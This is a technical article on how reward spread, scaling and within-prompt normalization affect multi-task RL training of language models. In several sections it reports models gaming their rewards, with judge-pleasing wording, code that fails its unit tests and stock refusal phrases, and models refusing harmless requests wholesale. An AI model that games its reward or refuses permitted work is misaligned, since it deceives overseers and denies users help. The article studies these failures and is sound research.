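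The researchers then compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on example answers. For each prompt, they recorded the spread in rewards before training and how much the average reward changed during it. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between the two was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised training. On ToTTo, where the model describes a table in a sentence, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.16. On both datasets, the tendency for average reward to change less on prompts with little spread was stronger under reinforcement learning.

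That could mean that the model never sampled a good response. To rule this out, Razin, Zhou and colleagues built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the exact gradient. They trained a network to spread its guesses over several labels for each example, then gave one label a reward of 1 and all others −1. For some examples, the label with reward 1 was one the network had learned to avoid, so nearly all its guesses scored −1. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training did so quickly.

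On NarrativeQA, default reinforcement learning reached an average training reward of 0.10. Standard remedies didn't help. The best of three higher learning rates reached only 0.05, and sampling with more randomness brought no improvement. A phase of supervised training beforehand raised the reward to 0.54, partly because it led the model to produce responses with different scores. The experiments used small models and task-specific rewards, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current models, which have already had a lot of supervised training.

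Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned from gradients to time. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[s(x)^2\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where the average runs over the training prompts and *s* is the spread under the starting model. With an eighth of the variance, the minimum time doubles. The proof covers ordinary language models with a KL penalty, but it assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. It also has a limit that matters for mixed training. Because the formula contains the *average* variance, it doesn't rule out that a prompt with no spread improves quickly thanks to what the model learns from other prompts.

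In their main experiment, Razin, Wang and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia against several reward models. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. One of the reward models ranked all responses exactly as ArmoRM did, but its scores were closer together. The table shows how properties of the reward models correlated with progress after one pass through the prompts.

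| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in the reward used for training | Correlation with gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of scores within prompts | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the starting model's own responses | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on responses from other models | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

Training on the perfectly accurate reward model, whose scores were squeezed close together, raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, training on one imperfect reward model even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. The negative correlations for accuracy are partly due to the squeezed model, which had perfect accuracy and the lowest variance, and the comparison involved only a handful of reward models.

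The researchers put all the reward models on a common scale, so the experiment compares how well each one separates responses. In preliminary tests, multiplying the scores by a constant didn't change the pattern. They suggest that scaling amplifies the noise in the gradient along with the signal. Differences in scale between prompts could still do harm, because multiplying every prompt's scores by the same constant leaves the balance between prompts unchanged.

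### A wide spread allows progress but doesn't guarantee it

The limits above are all upper limits. They prove that a narrow spread means a small gradient, but not that a wide spread means a large one. Leng and colleagues state a result in the other direction, the Variance–Progress Theorem. For a small enough step size η, one update on a prompt raises its expected reward by at least

$$\frac{\eta\,c_{\min}}{4}\,s(x)^2$$

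on average. The theorem assumes rewards between −1 and 1, a baseline equal to the prompt's mean, no KL penalty and a limit on how sharply the objective curves. It also assumes that the squared gradient is at least *c*_min times the variance, which is most of what one would want it to prove.

This last assumption can fail even if the Fisher information matrix is positive definite, meaning that every change to the weights alters some response's probability, although Leng and colleagues say that under mild conditions this is enough. For example, a model might have one weight and three equally likely responses, where raising the weight slightly makes the third more likely and the first less likely but doesn't change the second. If only the second response is correct, the rewards have a variance of 0.22 but the gradient is zero. A real model has billions of weights, so such exact cancellation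 is unlikely. But Ge and colleagues' result also implies, for their simple models, that no single value of *c*_min works for all prompts, because the squared gradient shrinks faster than the variance as *p* approaches 0 or 1.

Measurements support a weaker version of the claim. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and found that the gradient from the rewards grew steadily from the lowest group to the highest. The gradient from the KL penalty and a related term that encourages varied output was about the same in every group, so it dominated on low-variance prompts. They also trained four separate models, each on one quarter of the prompts ranked by variance, and performance fell steadily from the top quarter to the bottom one. (Difficulty may explain part of this, since prompts that a model always or never solves have no variance.)

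For spread to help learning, it also has to reflect something the model can control. In one of their tests, on a game where the character may slip on ice, selecting high-variance prompts helped when up to half of the moves were random, but the advantage disappeared at 80 per cent and above. With that much randomness, two identical plans could get different rewards by luck. An unreliable judge could cause the same problem by giving equally good poems different scores.

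Reward scores that reflect real differences in quality can still slow learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows for simple models that a mediocre response can gain probability and delay learning for an arbitrarily long time if the starting model writes it more often than the best response. Scoring the mediocre response lower than it deserves can then speed up learning.

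### Moving further means relying more on the reward model

Prompts with a wide spread have the opposite problem. Suppose again that scores follow a normal curve and that beta is 0.5. Training would raise the average score for answers about the planet by one standard deviation, to a level that about one in six of the starting model's answers reached. It would raise the average score for poems by four standard deviations, to a level that only one in 32,000 of the starting model's poems reached. The reward model's training data probably contain few poems that good, so its scores for them are mostly extrapolation.

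The formula implies that a wide spread takes the model further from its starting point. It is a plausible conjecture that the model then exploits more errors in the scores. Shang and colleagues prove part of the mechanism for a single prompt, a simple model and no KL penalty. Within a limited training time, an error in a response's score does little damage if the starting model almost never writes that response, but the longer training lasts, the rarer the response must be for this to hold. In this setting, multiplying the scores by four has the same effect as training four times as long, so with a wide spread these errors can do damage sooner.

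Experiments on whole training runs are consistent with this. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used raw reward scores to train models to be helpful and harmless, with KL penalties of different strengths. A separate evaluator found that quality declined among the models that had moved furthest from the starting model. In the Pythia experiment, long training against an imperfect reward model made the true reward level off sooner and sometimes fall. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a run on school maths problems in which the true reward collapsed as the gradient grew, and penalizing large gradients prevented the collapse. The paper's theory, which links steep peaks in the reward to errors, assumes continuous responses, so it doesn't strictly apply to text.

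None of these experiments widened the spread of scores on some prompts in a run and checked whether the model exploited scoring errors on those prompts first. It may not always do so, because a unit test can produce a wide spread and have few errors to exploit. A learned reward model, however, can give poems a wide spread of scores for reasons that have little to do with quality.

Changing beta for the whole run can't solve both problems. In the normal-curve example with a beta of 1, the poems moved 2 nats and the answers about the planet moved 0.125. Raising beta to 4 would hold the poems to 0.125 nats, but the answers about the planet would move 0.008 nats, which is hardly any training.

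## Which behaviours gain and which lose in practice?

In mixed training runs, coding and maths usually keep improving for longest when their rewards come from checking the answers. Behaviours scored without a known answer often improve at first and then get worse. Refusals can also spread from harmful requests to harmless ones. Most of the evidence points to rewards that favour the wrong response and training sets with too many or too few prompts of some type, though mismatched reward scales could also produce these patterns.

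### Unequal gradients from equal rewards

Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, measured how much different tasks contribute to the gradient. They used GRPO to train three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on two mixtures of tasks. One combined programming problems, competition maths from the MATH dataset, questions about financial tables (FinQA), and Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. The other combined basic arithmetic, MATH and the harder maths problems from DeepScaleR.

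Each task was equally likely to supply a prompt, and all tasks used the same reward: 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for the wrong format. The trainer also normalized the advantages, as GRPO usually does. So the tasks' scores were in the same units, and the normalization should have removed most differences in spread.

The gradients still differed greatly in size. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared length of the gradient was up to 15 times as large for code as for MATH. In the maths mixture, it was up to 33 times as large for arithmetic as for the other tasks. Arithmetic therefore trained, in effect, with a learning rate up to about 5.7 times as high (the square root of 33). If three tasks had gradients at right angles with squared lengths of 33, 1 and 1, the first would account for 94 per cent of the squared length of their sum.

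Tasks with larger gradients did not make larger gains. Wu and colleagues measured gain as the rise in average training reward around a given step. Code had the largest gradients of the four tasks throughout training but one of the smallest gains. Arithmetic had the smallest gains of the three maths tasks in the second half of training, when the model had almost nothing left to learn about it.

The researchers then sampled more prompts from tasks with larger gradients, while giving every task at least a 10 per cent chance of being chosen. The table shows average test accuracy in per cent.

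| Model | Four tasks, equal sampling | Four tasks, sampling by gradient | Maths, equal sampling | Maths, sampling by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 50.5 | 63.3 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.6 | 46.1 | 55.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 66.0 |

Five of the six averages fell. With the 7-billion-parameter model, arithmetic rose from 99.2 to 99.6 per cent, while DeepScaleR fell from 41.4 to 34.2. A large gradient is evidently a poor guide to where more training will help. However, the experiment made the imbalance worse. Wu and colleagues did not equalize the gradients and check whether the neglected tasks improved, so they have not shown how much harm the original imbalance did.

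They also couldn't explain why gradient sizes differed between tasks. Within a task, gradients grew with the average size of the advantage, but tasks with similar advantages had very different gradients. Average reward and the length of prompts and responses didn't explain the differences either. One possibility they did not test is that prompts within some tasks are more alike, so their gradients point in more similar directions and have a larger average. Two gradients of length 1 average to length 1 if they point the same way, but to length 0.71 if they are at right angles. Sums like 48 + 76 probably pull the weights in similar directions, while contest problems may not. Whatever the cause, putting every task on the same reward scale does not guarantee equal optimization pressure.

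### When high scores are a warning

Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance added five million new prompts to a training set of one million (*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The new prompts covered maths, coding, creative writing and other tasks, but adding them brought no improvement. Test scores peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined.

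Scoring depended on the type of prompt. A sandbox ran and checked programs. For maths and other reasoning problems, a trained judge compared the response with the known answer. For creative writing and most other requests, the judge compared the response with the best of several from the starting model, chosen by a Bradley–Terry reward model. The judge's scores ran from 0 to 1, and 0.5 meant the response was as good as the reference.

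About 90 per cent of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which nominally means that the model's response was better than the reference. When the researchers read the high-scoring responses, they found that many were worse than the reference and exploited flaws in the judge, for example by using patterns of wording that raised the score. This exploitation was more common and more severe at higher scores. These high scores were therefore partly an error in the reward, which rescaling would not have corrected.

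How long a behaviour kept improving depended on how it was scored. Tasks with automatic checkers improved throughout training. Tasks with a known answer for comparison improved until about step 2,800, and the rest only until about step 2,100. (The paper is inconsistent about maths in the first run. One passage describes steady improvement and another a rise followed by a fall.)

Shen and colleagues kept only the 10 per cent of new prompts with the lowest scores, reasoning that these were harder and less open to exploitation. Scores were distributed differently in different domains, so they normalized the scores within each domain before choosing. A single cutoff would have drawn too heavily on whichever domain scored lowest. They also changed the order of training, starting with code alone, then adding maths, and finally using the full mixture.

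The table shows results on the harder of two internal test sets for a model with about 150 billion parameters. The baseline trained on the original million prompts.

| Skill | Baseline | Low-scoring prompts added | Low-scoring prompts added, code and maths first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 29.5 | 31.3 | 31.2 |
| Instruction following | 36.3 | 35.9 | 36.4 |
| Science and maths | 28.0 | 30.8 | 31.9 |
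| Coding | 48.5 | 49.5 | 50.7 |
| Language processing | 29.5 | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| Knowledge | 45.6 | 45.7 | 45.5 |
| Understanding context | 36.8 | 36.1 | 36.6 |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 35.0 | 37.9 | 37.1 |
| Overall | 34.0 | 35.1 | 35.4 |

Most of the overall gain came from selecting prompts. Starting with code and maths helped those two skills but added only 0.3 points overall. In a separate human evaluation, the full method raised the overall score from 64.4 to 67.6. Creative writing rose from 52.1 to 54.6, but chance could explain the difference. Keeping 20 or 50 per cent of the new prompts, instead of 10 per cent, made the model worse.

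The study also contains rare evidence about the spread of scores. For each prompt, the researchers took five responses and measured how many edits it would take to turn one into another. Checkers and comparisons with a known answer gave quite different scores even to nearly identical responses, as they should when one wrong line breaks a program. Without a known answer, the judge gave similar responses almost the same score, and the gap in scores grew with the number of edits. So scores on creative prompts spread widely mainly when the texts looked very different.

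Shen and colleagues suspect that learning these coarse differences early makes it harder for a model to learn fine ones later. After their changes, responses to creative prompts stayed more varied than in the baseline, while responses to reasoning prompts became less varied. But they changed only which prompts the model saw and in what order, not the size of the rewards, so the results can't separate the effect of spread from the effect of an exploitable judge.

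### A collapse in coding

An older experiment from Meta showed a more dramatic failure. In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on general chat, instruction following, maths and code, engaging conversation, and harmful requests. In the PPO version, a single reward model, trained on the preference data for all the tasks together, scored every prompt. The table gives results in per cent before and after 600 steps of PPO.

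| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 13.3 | 24.8 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 18.8 | 24.3 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 75 | 81 |
| MATH | 44 | 46 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 88 | 91 |
| MBPP (short programs), no examples in the prompt | 51 | 0.2 |
| MBPP, four examples in the prompt | 57 | 62 |
| HumanEval (programs), no examples | 15 | 0.6 |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70 | 66 |
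| Unsafe responses to hostile prompts | 3 | 3 |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 16 | 12 |

Chat improved most and maths improved a little, but coding scores without worked examples collapsed. The model could evidently still program, because its coding scores with four worked examples hardly changed. Training had changed its responses to plain requests for code so that they scored higher with the reward model but failed more unit tests.

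A mismatch in scale is unlikely to explain the decline in coding. Xu and colleagues also tested their method without its correctness checks. This version used separate reward models for different tasks and scored every response from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a baseline response. Coding without examples still declined sharply after about 180 steps. With the checks, it rose to 63 per cent on MBPP and 76 per cent on HumanEval. The important change was giving no credit to programs that failed their tests.

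Xu and colleagues also warn that a reward model may give high scores to refusals of harmless requests, which would make a language model too cautious. In their PPO run, however, needless refusals fell from 16 to 12 per cent. A version of their method that included a check for needless refusals reduced them to 4 per cent, although unsafe responses rose to 5 per cent.

### How refusals spread

At one stage, many of Anthropic's early models were too cautious and gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive question, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The paper attributes this to optimizing too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The trained model's harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from,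 while its helpfulness scores were in the ordinary range.

A wider spread of scores on harmful prompts would produce this pattern, but the way Anthropic collected its data could also explain it. For harmlessness, annotators had picked the *more harmful* of two responses, so the data contained few examples of excellent responses to harmful requests. Anthropic partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, without changing the scores.

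Excessive caution can also lower a model's safety ratings. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic told raters to prefer the more thoughtful of two equally harmless responses. Under this instruction, harmlessness ratings for the earlier kind of model fell late in training, and the researchers suspected this was because the model had become more evasive.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how a small gap in the preference data led an OpenAI model to refuse every safe request in the test set after its first PPO run with human safety data. Annotators had rated four responses to each prompt, but only a third of the data for safe prompts included a refusal as a bad example. Overall, the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. The reward model, whose training set was only 1 per cent safety data, learned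 to score needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers.

The reward gap between answering and refusing a safe request was close to zero. Training on harmful prompts pushed the model towards refusing, and the rewards on safe prompts did little to counter this. Doubling or tripling such a small gap would not have helped much. The researchers instead added a refusal as a bad example for every safe prompt and retrained the reward model. The next language model no longer refused everything.

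The mixture of prompts also matters. When Mu and colleagues used more prompts that call for a firm refusal, relative to prompts the model should answer, the model became safer but refused more safe requests. They also had a small set of prompts about self-harm, which call for a sympathetic refusal. Increasing these from about a quarter of the number of safe prompts to roughly equal improved the style of those refusals without worsening the other safety measures.

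### Rewards that differ by hand

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models, which read images and text, to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They deliberately used rewards with different gaps.

| Kind of prompt | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 | 6 in favor of refusing |
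| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 | 3 in favor of answering |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 | 1.5 in favor of refusing |

This reward checks only whether a response contains a phrase such as "I cannot", with small adjustments for length and repetition. A larger model judged whether each of the trained model's responses exploited the reward, for example by refusing needlessly, using a stock refusal or giving a generic answer. With only risky and harmless prompts, it judged that 42.6 per cent of the 2-billion-parameter model's responses did so, compared with 18.3 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model. It still rated 54.9 per cent of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses as worse than those from before reinforcement learning.

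Adding ambiguous prompts to both training and testing raised the smallest model's rate to 48.1 per cent. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the asymmetric rewards. That is plausible for the ambiguous prompts, where the reward favours refusing, but it is less clear that the 6-to-3 ratio caused the problem on the others. They used GRPO, which normally divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, and this would largely cancel the ratio. Even without the division, the two types were not far from balanced, because the training set had 415 harmless prompts with a reward gap of 3 and 234 risky ones with a gap of 6, which gives totals of 1,245 and 1,404.

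The reward also has a flaw unrelated to the ratio. It subtracts 0.01 for every word, so a vague answer of 20 words scores one point more than a useful one of 120 words. If the model answers a harmless question in all its sampled responses, this length penalty may account for most of the remaining differences in reward that it can learn from. The measured rate includes generic answers, so the penalty could explain part of that rate.

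A second reward gave credit for matching words in a reference answer and slightly favored answering ambiguous prompts. The rate fell to 25.5 per cent for the smallest model and 11.9 per cent for the largest. The gaps for refusing and answering became 4.5 and 2.5 before a common rescaling, which is nearly the same ratio as before. The improvement therefore owes more to what the new reward measured than to a better balance between the two types. (Adding ambiguous prompts still raised the smallest model's rate, to 30.6 per cent, although the new reward no longer favored refusing them.)

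In a separate stress test, responses earned 5 points for one exact refusal phrase, whatever the prompt. Between 48 and 53 per cent of responses exploited this reward under GRPO, and 67 to 68 per cent under RLOO, a similar method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Yao and colleagues suggest that this division weakened the extreme reward under GRPO. But with the smallest model, DAPO, a variant of GRPO that normally keeps the division, did about as badly as RLOO, so the division can't be the whole explanation.

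### One reward runs out before another

The balance between rewards can also change during training. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) wanted a model to consider harmful interpretations of a request in its private reasoning and still give a safe answer. They hoped it would then recognize harmless requests that only look dangerous. On harmful prompts, the model earned up to 1 point for a safe answer and up to 0.3 for harmful reasoning. On harmless prompts, its reward was the average of a reward model's score and a judge's. Half the prompts were harmful and half were harmless, and the same KL penalty applied to both.

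At first, the trainer added the two rewards for harmful prompts together. The answers soon became safe, so the reward for safe answers differed little between responses. The reward for harmful reasoning then dominated, even though its maximum was less than a third as large. The model's reasoning became far more harmful than intended, including on harmless prompts, and its answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. Kim and Kumar attribute the side effect to the shared KL penalty. A type of prompt whose reward remains hard to maximize can therefore keep changing the model long after another type has stopped, regardless of the rewards' ranges.

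Kim and Kumar addressed this by computing separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer, and applying each only to its own part of the response. They combined resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless prompts into one score, with a maximum of 1. The final model scored 0.930. A model trained on the sum of the two rewards scored 0.910, and one rewarded only for safe answers on harmful prompts scored 0.892. The summed reward therefore did better than the simpler one on this measure, although helpfulness fell during training.

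### Changing only the scale

None of these studies multiplied all the rewards for one prompt type by a constant, kept everything else the same, and measured how the model then behaved on each type. An appendix to Mu and colleagues' paper comes closest.

Their method adds a rule-based reward to the score *r* of a reward model trained only for helpfulness. A language model estimates the probability that each of about 20 statements is true of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "judges the user". If $\phi_i$ are these estimates and related features, the total reward on safety prompts is

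$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

The weights $w_i$ come from pairs of responses that the safety policy ranks. For each pair, fitting minimizes

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R(x,y_{\text{worse}}) - R(x,y_{\text{better}})\big)$$

which is zero once the better response leads by at least 1 point. For example, if the helpfulness model gives instructions for a bomb 5 points and a polite refusal 2, the rules have to favor the refusal by at least 4. If the helpfulness scores were ten times as large, the rules would have to favor it by 31. The fitted weights thus adapt to the scale of the reward model.

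For comparison, the researchers set the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal response down to −1 for disallowed content, and then multiplied them all by ten. The table shows results in per cent for a medium-sized model. (The appendix seems to have swapped the headings for safety and needless refusals. The columns here follow the paper's text.)

| Reward | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
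|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, no safety prompts | 84.9 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Reward model trained with human safety data | 99.3 | 75.3 | 93.8 |
| Fitted rules | 94.5 | 93.7 | 76.7 |
| Hand-set rules | 96.2 | 90.3 | 2.9 |
| Hand-set rules, ten times larger | 98.6 | 87.7 | 67.5 |

Making the rules ten times larger changed style the most. The model also became somewhat safer. It refused slightly more safe requests, but that difference is small enough to be chance. The larger rules did not make the model nearly as cautious as the human safety data did, perhaps because they also penalize needless refusals ten times as heavily.

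However, the multiplication also changed which response scores best, so its effects can't be credited to spread alone. In the bomb example, the original hand-set rules score an ideal refusal 2 points above the instructions, but the instructions still have the higher total reward by 1 point. After the multiplication, the rules score the refusal 20 points higher, and its total reward is higher by 17. To isolate spread, Mu and colleagues would have had to multiply the whole of *R* on the safety prompts, including the helpfulness score, and leave the other prompts alone.

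## What does normalizing within each prompt fix, and what does it distort?

Every version of within-prompt normalization subtracts the mean of the prompt's scores, which removes differences in average score between prompts and has few drawbacks. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of those scores, which removes differences in spread. Dividing automatically puts learned and rule-based rewards on one scale, but it can amplify scoring noise and erase differences in reward that developers intended.

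### Subtracting the mean

For *G* responses to one prompt with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage after subtracting the mean is

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j} r_j$$

In the lighthouse example, this removes the levels of 4 and 8 but leaves the poems with four times the spread.

Subtracting the group mean gives the same advantages as RLOO, which leaves each response out of its own baseline, except that each advantage is multiplied by (*G* − 1)/*G*, where *G* is the number of responses to the prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the learning rate can compensate for this constant. But if coding prompts had 16 responses each and poems only two, the factors would be 15/16 and 1/2, and this difference alone would give poems little more than half the weight of code.

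Group size also determines how noisy the baseline is. If the scores have variance *s*², the leave-one-out advantage for a group of *G* responses has variance *s*²·*G*/(*G* − 1). That is twice the ideal value of *s*² with two responses, but only 7 per cent above it with 16.

Subtracting the mean leaves the objective unchanged only if a response's score doesn't depend on the other responses in its group. Some developers break this condition by rewarding variety, for example to stop a model from writing the same poem every time. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting the group mean then penalizes a response for raising the others' scores. In a group of two, a bonus for being different raises both scores equally, so subtracting the mean cancels it. Two different but equally good poems each get an advantage of zero, as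 do two copies of the same poem.

Gao and colleagues trained a model with two responses per question to match the distribution of people's answers in opinion surveys. They subtracted each question's mean reward but didn't divide by the standard deviation. The model collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. A corrected method, which credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward, reduced the error to 0.08.

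### Dividing by the standard deviation

With division, the advantage becomes

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s + \epsilon}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the group's scores and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The table shows two groups whose scores differ by 4 and by 0.4.

| Scores | Advantages after subtracting the mean | Advantages after also dividing |
|---|---|---|
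| 2, 2, 6, 6 | −2, −2, +2, +2 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| 7.8, 7.8, 8.2, 8.2 | −0.2, −0.2, +0.2, +0.2 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |

Multiplying all of a prompt's scores by a constant therefore has no effect. But equal advantages don't guarantee equal gradients, as Wu and colleagues' measurements showed.

Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the relative distances between scores within a group, but with only two responses it keeps only which one scored higher. In larger groups, rare successes get large advantages. One correct answer among 16 gets an advantage of 3.87 with division and 0.94 without it.

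Dividing by the standard deviation also changes where the KL penalty stops the model. In the earlier two-response example with beta at 1, the better response ended with a probability of 60 per cent when the reward gap was 0.4 and 98 per cent when it was 4. With division and groups of 16, the model stops at about 97 per cent for either gap, so a trivial preference can move it as far as a strong one. The gradient shrinks as the model comes to favor one response, but the standard deviation also shrinks, and dividing by it offsets part of the gradient's decline.

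### The dispute over difficulty bias

With pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where *p* is the success rate. Dividing by it multiplies the prompt's gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This factor is 2 at a success rate of 50 per cent and about 4.6 at 5 or 95 per cent.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a "question-level difficulty bias" in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, because very easy and very hard questions get more weight than those in the middle. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), still subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also drops GRPO's division by response length, which penalizes long wrong answers too lightly. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 43.3 per cent on the AIME 2024 maths competition. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes, that result doesn't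 isolate the effect of removing the standard deviation.

Very hard prompts have small gradients before division, so the weight of 4.6 does not mean that they dominate training. The table shows the size of the update for very large groups and a simple model with one parameter per prompt, the logarithm of the odds of success.

| Success rate | Weight added by dividing | Update without dividing | Update with dividing |
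|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or 95% | 4.6 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 20% or 80% | 2.5 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A prompt that the model solves half the time produces the largest update, with or without dividing by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards. Without division, its update is 5.3 times as large as that of a prompt the model solves 5 per cent of the time, and division reduces this ratio to 2.3.

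*DisCO* (2025) therefore objects to Dr. GRPO as well, arguing that it still favors questions of medium difficulty by giving each question a weight of *p*(1 − *p*). Liu and colleagues say that dropping the division gives all questions equal weight. The two claims are compatible because Liu and colleagues measure how much an increase in the success rate counts, while *DisCO* measures how strongly training separates correct responses from wrong ones.

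Bay and Yearick connect the two views with an exact formula for a single group. If *k* of *G* answers are correct, the GRPO update is

$$g = s\,(\bar g_{+} - \bar g_{-}), \qquad s = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\bar g_{+}$ and $\bar g_{-}$ are the average gradients of the log-probability for the correct and the wrong answers. Without division, the multiplier is *s*² instead of *s*. Neither method gives every prompt the same multiplier.

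Their reply to the charge of bias, building on earlier work by Thrampoulidis and colleagues, is that division optimizes a different function of the success rate. Without division, training raises the average of *p*. With division and large groups, it raises the average of

$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

The derivative of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the disputed weight. On this scale, a rise from 5 to 10 per cent adds 0.19 and a rise from 50 to 55 per cent adds 0.10, so the same five-point gain counts almost twice as much on the harder prompt. A rise from 90 to 95 per cent also adds 0.19.

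Both functions are highest when the model solves every prompt, so the choice between them matters when training stops early or when prompts compete for the model's capacity. The reply answers the mathematical question, but it doesn't show that anyone wants this particular function. A developer who turns on division for numerical stability is also choosing how much to value progress at each success rate.

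Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the effect using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates over 64 attempts at each of 215,608 maths problems in the Big-Math dataset. With very large groups, problems with success rates below 10 or above 90 per cent would contribute 13.9 per cent of the gradient without division and 24.7 per cent with it. In their simulated training run with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3 to 17.0 per cent, because eight attempts at such a problem often all succeed or all fail.

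In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of problems reached an average success rate of 99 per cent with division and 88 per cent without it. But each simulated problem had its own weight, so progress on one could not hurt another. Because *s* is never above 0.5, division also makes every pass-or-fail update at least twice as large, which may explain part of the difference.

### Groups with identical scores

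When all the responses to a prompt get the same score, every advantage is zero, with or without division. The prompt then contributes nothing through its rewards. For pass-or-fail rewards, the chance of such a group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight responses, the chance that all of them get the same score is less than 1 per cent for a prompt that the model solves half the time, but 66 per cent for one that it solves 5 per cent of the time. Across Big-Math, Bay and Yearick calculate that 59 per cent of groups of four would have identical scores, as would 44 per cent of groups of eight and 17 per cent of groups of 64. Larger groups can't help with the 11 per cent of problems that Llama solved in all or none of the 64 attempts.

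A change in the prompt can decide whether training works at all. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school maths. With no worked examples in the prompt, the model solved 0.08 per cent of problems, so 99.4 per cent of groups of eight would have been entirely wrong and provided no training signal. Three worked examples raised its success rate to 18.3 per cent, and about 80 per cent of groups then provided a training signal.

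One remedy is to stop subtracting the group mean. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports a Dr. GRPO run with groups of four in which 69 per cent of groups gave no gradient, and the model gained only 2.9 points over 200 steps. Giving every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the other answers in the group, raised the result by another 45.4 points. With groups of eight, the difference was much smaller, at 85.8 against 81.7 per cent.

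This remedy amounts to a fixed baseline of 0.5 for every prompt. In a run that mixes kinds of prompts, it would bring back the problems of sharing one baseline across prompts with different reward levels.

DAPO keeps the group mean but discards groups with identical scores and draws more prompts, which can change the mixture of prompt types. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from the training of a model for English and eight Indian languages. A judge scored 70 per cent of the prompts, and pass-or-fail checks scored the other 30 per cent. The judge ranked responses against each other, so its groups never had identical scores. The trainer discarded 35 to 49 per cent of the pass-or-fail groups, which shifted the mixture in the model's updates from the intended 70:30 to about 80:20. The team had monitored only the judge's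 prompts and missed the shift at first.

Discarding groups also skews the averages in those that remain. A prompt with a 5 per cent success rate survives only if at least one answer is correct, so the average success rate in surviving groups of eight is about 15 per cent. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that correct answers to hard prompts get too small an advantage in such groups, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias. Their correction, which reweights advantages by difficulty, improved results on five maths benchmarks. But the bias applies only to surviving groups. When the average includes the discarded groups, which would have contributed zero anyway, mean subtraction gives the right expected update apart from the factor (*G* − 1)/*G*.

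### When a small spread is mostly noise

A learned reward model rarely gives two different texts the same score. Suppose four correct answers about the planet score 8.00, 8.00, 8.02 and 8.02 because of trivial differences in wording. If we only subtract the mean, their advantages are ±0.01 and the prompt has almost no influence. Dividing by the standard deviation as well makes them ±1, as large as those for the poems.

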